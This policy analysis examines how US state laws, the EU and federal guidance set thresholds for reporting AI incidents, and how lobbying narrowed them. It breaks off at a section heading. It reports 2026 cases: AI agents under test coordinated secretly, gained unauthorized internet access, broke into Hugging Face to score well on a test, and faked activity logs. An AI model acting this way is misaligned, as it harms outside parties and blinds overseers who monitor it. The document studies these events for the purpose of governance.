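Lawmakers set the thresholds for reporting AI incidents by bargaining over definitions, and in California and New York the bargaining left companies with less to report. California requires a developer to report the theft of its most powerful AI model only if someone dies or is injured as a result, while an earlier draft would have required a report of any such theft. A legislative committee recorded that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' objections, but nobody took credit for that particular change. The evidence that companies influenced New York's law is weaker and consists mostly of timing.

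States fought to keep FEMA's damage indicator low, but AI developers, who gain little from reporting, have reason to want a high threshold.

### What companies must report

| Rule | Applies from | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority |
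| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
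| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Serious incidents | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office |
| US federal guidance | October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | None in statute | None in statute |

The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU's threshold is normally 10^25. The enacted California text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the New York rules, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes those of Illinois and the EU.

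California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has, which leaves less room for delay. Under the International Health Regulations, a government's 24-hour deadline starts only after it has assessed the outbreak.

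METR notes that after the first report, companies under the EU's code must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause. In California, a developer that learns more "may" amend its report.

The public will see little of what companies tell California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines the incidents and leaves out names. Outsiders won't be able to use it to check individual cases, as they could with Trump's disaster refusals. Members of the public can report incidents themselves, but the office doesn't have to review what they send.

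California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The federal guidance, from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, focuses on control rather than injury. It defines a control incident as an AI agent's significant uninstructed action that compromises its operator's controls. Guidance alone doesn't create a legal duty for a private developer, but SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal guidance as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the federal standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the designated guidance would then violate California law if it failed to meet the federal standard.

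### Which incidents require an injury

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
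4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

The law's best-known numbers come from its definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

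These numbers therefore matter for the second and fourth kinds of incident. A single injury is enough for the first and third. The second kind is ambiguous, because a risk of killing hundreds of people could materialize and kill only ten. A company could argue that such an event falls below the threshold, while a regulator could reply that the law refers to harm from the risk and sets no minimum for that harm.

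If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the third clause wouldn't apply, and the second might not. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the first clause wouldn't apply. In the EU, the same theft would be a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due in five days.

The bill's casualty threshold was initially 100. At a hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked where the figure came from and said it seemed like a lot. Erik Mebust, a spokesperson for the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." By contrast, FEMA's original threshold of $1 per resident corresponded to a share of state spending. The committee's July 16 amendments lowered the bill's casualty threshold to 50, which made this part of the bill stricter.

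### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered near misses. The 2024 bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft or escape of model weights. Critical harm included mass casualties and, in some circumstances, damage of at least $500 million. Reporting was a small part of the bill, which also required safety plans before training, a way to shut models down, and outside audits.

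Opponents focused on those larger duties. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. On August 15, 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. The signers included Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, according to the House Science Committee Democrats. The eight argued that developers could not reasonably control everything users did with their products and emphasized the likely effect on open-source software, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

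Newsom vetoed the bill about six weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) described fierce opposition from technology companies, including OpenAI and Meta, and called the intervention by members of Congress unusual.

The veto message only partly supports the idea that the letter changed Newsom's mind. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren argued that rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should make them. Newsom also asked for rules based on evidence, but he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

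In his veto message, as the legislature later quoted it, Newsom didn't object to requiring reports of near misses, but the veto blocked that requirement along with the rest of the bill. Some supporters of the bill thought lobbying had weakened it even before the veto. In August, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) argued in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* that the technology lobby had already removed much of its force. They ran a group that campaigned for AI safeguards, so their account wasn't neutral.

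### How SB 53 came to require injuries

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers report incidents, and noted that similar reporting systems in other fields collect reports of near misses. Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to follow the recommendations. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), from July and September, show what happened to the bill.

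| Provision | July 2025, with committee amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or unauthorized access to weights | Always reportable | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or loss of property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
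| A model first reaches a dangerous-capability threshold | Reportable | Dropped |
| Recipient of reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | Dropped |

The September analysis is the best evidence of influence. It lists changes that lawmakers made to narrow the bill "to address opposition concerns", including limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. It also records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

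The industry's letters allow a closer check. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups sent the committee detailed objections.

| What the trade groups wanted in July | What the enacted law does |
|---|---|
| Count harm from a single incident, not from a whole "scheme, or course of conduct" | Agrees |
| Exclude publicly available information and harm to which the model made no material contribution | Agrees |
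| Stop treating help with a cyberattack as a dangerous capability | Counts only attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
| Deny the attorney general broad power to redefine who is covered | Removes the power |
| Allow more time when an investigation is incomplete | Keeps 15 days, but lets developers amend reports |
| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Has no such period |
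| Base coverage on a model's risk instead of its developer's size | Keeps the computing line and adds a revenue line |

The groups got much of what they wanted on definitions but less on enforcement. In letters that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in July, they complained of "vague triggers" and asked for a focus on actual harms, but they didn't specifically ask lawmakers to make theft of model weights reportable only after an injury.

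That change appeared on September 5. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the final changes followed talks among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer. Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill, had provided technical assistance, and Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group. Any of these participants could have suggested the wording.

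OpenAI separately asked Newsom in a letter to treat companies that comply with federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The enacted law allows this for federal standards that the Office of Emergency Services designates, but not for international ones. Others may have suggested the same idea, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the letter led to the provision.

The concessions did not immediately win over the trade groups. On September 11 the committee still listed five organizations as opposed and four as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill further, though it warned that some might not have had time to update their positions. The legislature passed the bill over the next two days, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

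### What Governor Hochul changed

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition. A company would have had to report certain events, including theft of a model or a loss of control, if those events gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." A spokesperson for the bill's Senate author told the San Francisco Public Press that the definition could include events that had not yet led to harm.

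New York governors can negotiate amendments to a bill that the legislature has already passed. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted in October that Governor Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring RAISE closer to SB 53. This would help answer the complaint that states were creating a "patchwork" of different rules. Hochul signed the act on December 19 with amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

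According to Gluck, New York's final act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. The state thus gave up its broader test for near misses. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

However, the amendments kept New York's 72-hour deadline and its "reasonable belief" standard. They also gave regulators the power to write detailed rules and removed language that would have limited the act to harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If Hochul had wanted only to copy California, she would have accepted its 15-day deadline, and a wish to satisfy companies would hardly explain why she gave regulators more power.

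Gluck's comparison identifies the changes but not who asked for them. Technology companies had campaigned against differing state laws, and the changes gave them more uniform definitions and lower fines. Lobbying could explain this, but a governor who thought uniform rules were better would have made similar changes. The evidence of influence is therefore stronger in California, where a committee gave the reason in writing.

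Illinois later adopted a law similar to California's but with the shorter 72-hour deadline. It also requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement California had dropped. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws. Later states have tightened deadlines and oversight, but they have largely adopted California's definition of an incident and, with it, California's higher threshold.

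### The case for narrower definitions

Some of the narrowing was sensible. The July draft covered any unauthorized access to model weights, so an employee who opened the wrong file might have created a reportable incident. It also covered deception of a developer even when the behavior posed little danger. Too many trivial reports can keep an office from finding the serious ones. Suppose an office can study 100 reports a year. If it receives 1,000, of which 20 matter, and picks at random, it will probably find about two of them. If a narrower rule produces 50 reports, of which ten matter, it can find all ten.

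Such a flood of reports would be less likely under SB 53, because the law applies to so few companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted five that met its thresholds for both computing and revenue. Some of them might still have filed many reports to be safe if the definition had remained vague.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also warned that weak safeguards for incident reports could make the public less safe. Detailed reports would interest criminals and foreign governments. That is a good reason to protect the reports and limit what they contain, but a weaker reason not to tell the state about a theft at all, and SB 53 already keeps the reports confidential.

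There was also a good argument for dropping the duty to report when a model first reached a dangerous-capability threshold. The draft would have let developers define those thresholds. A company that set a cautious, low threshold would have had to report sooner than a rival with a higher one, so the rule could have encouraged companies to raise their thresholds. But lawmakers could have dealt with this by setting a common threshold.

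The injury requirement for stolen weights is harder to defend. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, pointed out that someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. The authorities need a warning before the thief uses the model. Limiting reports to deliberate or substantial thefts would have excluded trivial cases without waiting for an injury, and the EU's code shows that regulators can ask for such reports.

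A narrow law may have been better than another veto, as supporters of SB 53 could argue, since Newsom had rejected the broader bill a year earlier. That justifies compromising to get a law passed, but it doesn't show that the injury requirement is a good way to detect danger.

### How crash reporting was loosened

In 2021, before the frontier AI laws, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver assistance system was operating at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. The order gives regulators data on many more events than the frontier AI laws are likely to.

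Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the crash-reporting requirement, which Tesla opposed. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported under the order by mid-October. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump.

NHTSA kept the order but loosened it in June 2025. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, but they still had to report one that involved a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. If an automated-driving crash caused only property damage, they had to report it only when the damage was at least $1,000. Companies also got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

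Tesla had a reasonable complaint about the old rule. Its cars automatically send the company detailed data, so it learns of crashes that other manufacturers may miss. People familiar with Tesla's view told Reuters that the company considered the rule unfair because better data made its record look worse. The same problem arises with disease surveillance, where a country that looks harder finds more cases. A towing exemption removes some less severe crashes from everyone's count but doesn't solve this problem, since Tesla would still detect more of the remaining crashes than a company with poorer data.

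Tesla's objections may have influenced the new thresholds. Tesla, which had close ties to the incoming president, opposed the order, the transition team recommended ending it, and NHTSA then relaxed it. But NHTSA did not abolish the order, as the transition team had recommended, and it presented the changes as a way to remove unnecessary reporting. Other companies also benefited. Without a record of the agency's internal reasoning, it is unclear how much Tesla's objections mattered.

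Disputes over timeliness continued after the deadline was loosened. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because some of its crash reports had arrived months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Publicity and campaign money in 2026

Publicized incidents have since created pressure to lower the AI thresholds. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. By late August OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as a former opponent of SB 53, though it was not among the registered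 opponents in September 2025.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That review doesn't have to cover the definition of "critical safety incident". Legislators can still amend that definition, but the law doesn't require anyone to reconsider it regularly. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs," but that is only partly true of incident reporting.

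The federal guidance of October also followed the break-in, and its central category closely fits that kind of event. But federal agencies were already concerned about AI agents. On May 1, more than two months before the break-in, CISA (2026) had joined the NSA and agencies from four allied countries in publishing advice on adopting agents carefully. The July events may have influenced the new category or sped up the guidance. The effect of news coverage is also hard to separate from that of the events themselves, which gave officials evidence of a danger that injury-based definitions missed. Eisensee and Strömberg could compare thousands of disasters that struck on busy and quiet news days, but here there is only one decision to study.

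In August 2025, as lawmakers were completing SB 53, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta started its own committee to resist state regulation. In November, a month before Hochul signed RAISE, Leading the Future named the act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in the congressional elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

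This spending could have made politicians more cautious about incident rules, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. California and New York had settled their definitions before the election year began, so any effect on them must have come from the threat of spending.

The midterm results did not suggest that voters would punish lawmakers for regulating AI. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported that Wiener had won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat. If other politicians conclude that supporting AI rules carries little electoral risk, the threat of campaign spending may have less influence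 on the next thresholds.

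## What have AI incident rules caught and missed?

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 became public because companies disclosed them or reporters found them. None became public through California's reporting law. The state says the law did not require a report of the biggest one, which fell outside the legal definition of a reportable incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several AI models, including a research prototype used only internally. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. AI agents in test runs that were supposed to be separate found a way to pass messages to one another. They gained internet access that OpenAI had not authorized and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, apparently looking for information to help them do well on the test. According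 to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents found the message board used to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, as a background paper from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Two Assembly committees held a hearing on August 10, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). John Lindsay of OpenAI testified that the company had found no evidence that the agents reached its own customers' data or had broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

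### SB 53, clause by clause

Snow didn't say how the state reached that conclusion, but anyone can compare the event with the four kinds of critical safety incident in the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces.

| Clause | What the break-in involved | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft of, a frontier model's weights | Unauthorized access to another company's systems | Any sign that frontier model weights were involved; a death or injury |
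| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight; models evading their developer's control | Any sign of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Agents acting outside the limits OpenAI had set | A death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Falsified activity logs | Possibly nothing |

The clause on catastrophic risk has one part on what the model did and another on how much harm could follow. The break-in fits the first part well, since Snow testified that no human had directed it. For the second part, the law counts damage to intangible property, so stolen data could contribute to the $1 billion. But nothing that OpenAI or the state has described comes near that figure. A regulator could argue that the risk was catastrophic even though the harm was small, because agents that can break into one company unaided might have chosen a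 more dangerous target, but the state evidently did not take that view.

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". Lindsay told the committees that the phrase had both technical and legal meanings and that OpenAI could not yet classify the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, described the clause as requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the enacted text, a single injury is enough, but no one has reported any injuries.

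The deception clause doesn't require an injury, and the case for applying it is stronger than the state's answer suggests. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The clause exempts "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its tests to elicit hacking, so the exemption doesn't apply if "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. The deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents attacked a company together without instructions to do so, which is some evidence of increased risk, but the law doesn't say how to measure the increase.

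METR's report came out after Snow testified, so the state may not have known about the logs when he spoke. In September his office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but this incident may still have met the deception clause.

Even if SB 53 had applied, the state might have learned little. The law requires its reporting form to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law.

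The law does give the state another source of information about unreleased models. Normally every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could have covered OpenAI's prototype, but they contain a company's own judgment of what might go wrong, and the company can send one without mentioning anything that has already gone wrong.

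### The definition OpenAI proposed

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin reports that it wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

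With the word "could", the definition would not require an injury or even a successful attack. It is otherwise narrow, because the conduct must threaten an outside party's information. The table applies this definition, SB 53 and the federal guidance on control incidents to several real and invented events.

| Event, with no one injured | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
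| Agents under test break into another company, as at Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| An agent attacks a real company because testers left it connected to the internet | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
| Agents falsify their developer's logs but never leave its systems | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if significant |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | No | No | No |
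| An uninstructed agent gets past its operator's controls and shuts down a water plant without reading any files | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A chatbot gradually worsens many users' delusions | No | No | No |

OpenAI's wording closely fits the July break-in but covers other dangers poorly. It would exclude an agent that sabotaged its developer's safety monitoring, although that might be an early warning of a much worse failure. These gaps may exist partly because OpenAI published the proposal as a short LinkedIn post, and a bill would need fuller language.

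The request to cover models under evaluation also addresses only part of the problem. SB 53's exemption for evaluations appears only in the deception clause, and its definition of catastrophic risk already includes risks from developing a model. Removing the injury requirement would do more to make an event like this one reportable. Covering models under evaluation could matter more for those early in training, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it so far, and a half-trained model might not yet count.

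OpenAI had commercial reasons to ask for stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, notes that the company had previously lobbied against SB 53, and cites one chief executive, Darren Kimura, who thinks competitors may find the added costs harder to absorb. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for better monitoring and been embarrassed by a public failure has something to gain if the law makes its rivals do the same. This may explain why OpenAI's position changed so soon after the break-in, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

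### How California responded

On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The agencies had until November 16 to make recommendations on several subjects, including expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The Assembly scheduled a hearing on SB 53's results for October 27 (California State Assembly, 2026, *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*).

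On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleged that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Two days later, the governor's office announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

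California thus sued over an event that its emergency office had said was not reportable. The two positions are compatible, since a company can be at fault for an event it had no duty to report. But OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and was in court less than four months later, so another developer might decide that silence is safer. Or it might reason that the state sued over the safeguards, and that OpenAI would have been worse off if it had been caught hiding the break-in.

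### How long the public waited

Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, and Snow testified that the company noticed similar misbehavior in the weeks before the attack but did not fix the problem in time. If the law had required a report within 15 days of the May activity, it would have been due by mid-June, possibly before the agents reached Hugging Face.

It is hard to know how alarming that activity looked at the time. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from June 26 through July 13. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. A company that discloses voluntarily can decide which questions outsiders may examine, whereas a regulator with legal powers could ask what OpenAI knew in May. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic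 risk, but it doesn't require a company to give a full account.

Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Kyla Guru of Anthropic testified that the company then reviewed about 141,000 logs of its tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open. The organizations had names similar to those of the intended targets. Guru said that Claude had not broken out of a sandbox, that no customer data was affected and that Anthropic had notified the organizations.

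Three cases in 141,000 logs is one in 47,000, so a company that wasn't looking for such events could easily miss them. Guru also said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 "encourages" developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but doesn't require them to, even when someone is hurt.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | How the public learned |
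|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May 2026 | Not publicly known | Reuters, early September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | June to July 2026 | Irregular activity in May | OpenAI, July 21 |
| Claude enters three organizations' systems | Before Anthropic's review | After July 21 | Anthropic, soon after its review |

Meta disclosed a similar incident that summer. In October Anthropic disclosed more, including one involving 20 visa forms and another involving a false tip to police in Philadelphia. A false tip could easily lead to an injury, because it can send armed officers to someone's door. But under SB 53's clause on loss of control, the incident would become reportable only if someone was injured.

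### What a stress test found

Researchers had identified the injury requirement as a weakness before the break-in. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the rules as they stood in April. They also designed their own procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
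2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the incident escalates immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should treat them as a group?
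5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems share?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert to share information or offer support, or discards it. Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten cases.

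| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude for espionage; sexualized deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted where AI models would train on it |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
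| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. One limit is that its first criterion requires AI to have helped cause the event. This excluded the school shooting case, even though OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations.

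From the exercise and from reading the laws, Gomez and colleagues identified four patterns that lead rules to miss incidents:

- Rules wait for confirmed harm even when the danger comes earlier. A developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them.
- Rules assess each incident separately. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. One image might seem a moderate harm, while millions together are severe.
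- Some thresholds are too vague to test, and others leave large gaps. The EU counts infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a developer can't readily detect in its data. SB 53's figures are clear, but a data breach that hurt 10,000 people psychologically would fall below them.
- Rules look for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single day marks the start of such an incident.

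These patterns are plausible, but the exercise is weak evidence of how often the laws fail. The researchers ran the ten incidents through a procedure they had designed themselves, and nobody ran them through SB 53 or the AI Act in the same way. The researchers also chose the incidents and judged the results. All ten were notable enough to attract attention, so the test can't show how many trivial failures the procedure would escalate.

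Some results also depended heavily on judgment. Gomez and colleagues write that the deepfakes and the psychological harm met the severity threshold for escalation when they assessed the incidents as groups, but that neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm on the scale's numerical descriptions. Another team could reasonably have rated both cases lower.

The paper also slightly understates one gap. It cites SB 53's whistleblower section and says a theft of weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but the definition that governs companies' reports to the state omits property damage.

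The Hugging Face break-in was a better test of the first pattern because it happened after the researchers had assessed the rules. As they had warned, the developer saw the dangerous event, no one reported an injury, and the state said the law did not apply. Under their third criterion, loss of control would have been enough to escalate the break-in.

### Why incident databases partly measure news coverage

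Because there is so little official data, researchers often use public databases of AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main ones work. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches media reports. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database uses a leaderboard to encourage them.

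An incident appears in a database only if someone notices it, makes it public and recognizes it as an AI incident. Suppose 200 incidents happen in each of two years. Reporters and volunteers pick up one in ten in the first year and, after a widely publicized hack, one in four in the second. The database would record 20 incidents in the first year and 50 in the second, although AI had become no more dangerous.

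Something like this probably happened in the summer of 2026. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI's announcement had alerted it to the problem, and reporters had new reason to look for similar cases. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a sharp rise after July 21, even though some of the events happened earlier. Databases can also miss harms that build up slowly, as television news missed droughts and food shortages.

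The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. AIAAIC's definition covers an event only once it "becomes public". Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on when to count repeated failures as one incident or many, so 700 agents attacking one company could be one entry or 700. Mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

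Companies' own monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The incident databases are useful for finding examples and studying their causes, but a rise in their totals is weak evidence that incidents are increasing.

### Have companies under-reported?

The s + v model predicted that AI developers would mostly under-declare, because reporting hurts them and brings few benefits. So far, no public case clearly shows a company failing to report an event that met SB 53's threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face might be such a case under the deception clause, but the office that receives the reports disagreed. The public record better fits a different problem, a threshold so high that a company can legally stay silent about a serious event.

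The voluntary disclosures count against the simplest form of the prediction, that a company reports only what it must. OpenAI's announcement is fairly easy to reconcile with the model, though. Testimony at the hearing shows that Hugging Face investigated the attack itself, so OpenAI could expect the truth to come out, and staying silent would have done little to protect it.

Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain that way. According to Snow, the affected businesses "had no idea that this was happening", so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time. But employees might have talked, and a later leak would have looked worse after OpenAI's admission. OpenAI may also have made disclosure easier, since the second company to admit a mistake attracts less blame than the first. Or Anthropic may have wanted other developers to check their own tests. The model can account for these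 explanations only if v can be positive, which makes its prediction less definite.

The German website incident fits the original prediction better. The public learned of it from Reuters at least three months after it happened, though it isn't clear when OpenAI understood what its agents had done. A handful of cases can't show how common such silence is, because incidents that companies keep quiet never enter the record.

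California has not yet published how many reports its AI incident portal has received. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether there had been any, and he gave no number. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's first summary is due on January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services' page for these summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed.

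A low number in January would be hard to interpret. It could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies failed to detect them, that companies detected them but didn't report them, or that the definition excluded them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi (2026) concludes that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. To tell the four explanations apart, the state would also need to know which events companies examined and decided not to report, which SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose.

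## Who decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

The company that built the model usually decides, using tests it chose and a threshold it wrote. Lawmakers have mostly relied on compute thresholds, legal cutoffs based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than judging its abilities directly. That number is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a proxy for danger, and by late 2026 it was a poor one.

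### Where the compute thresholds came from

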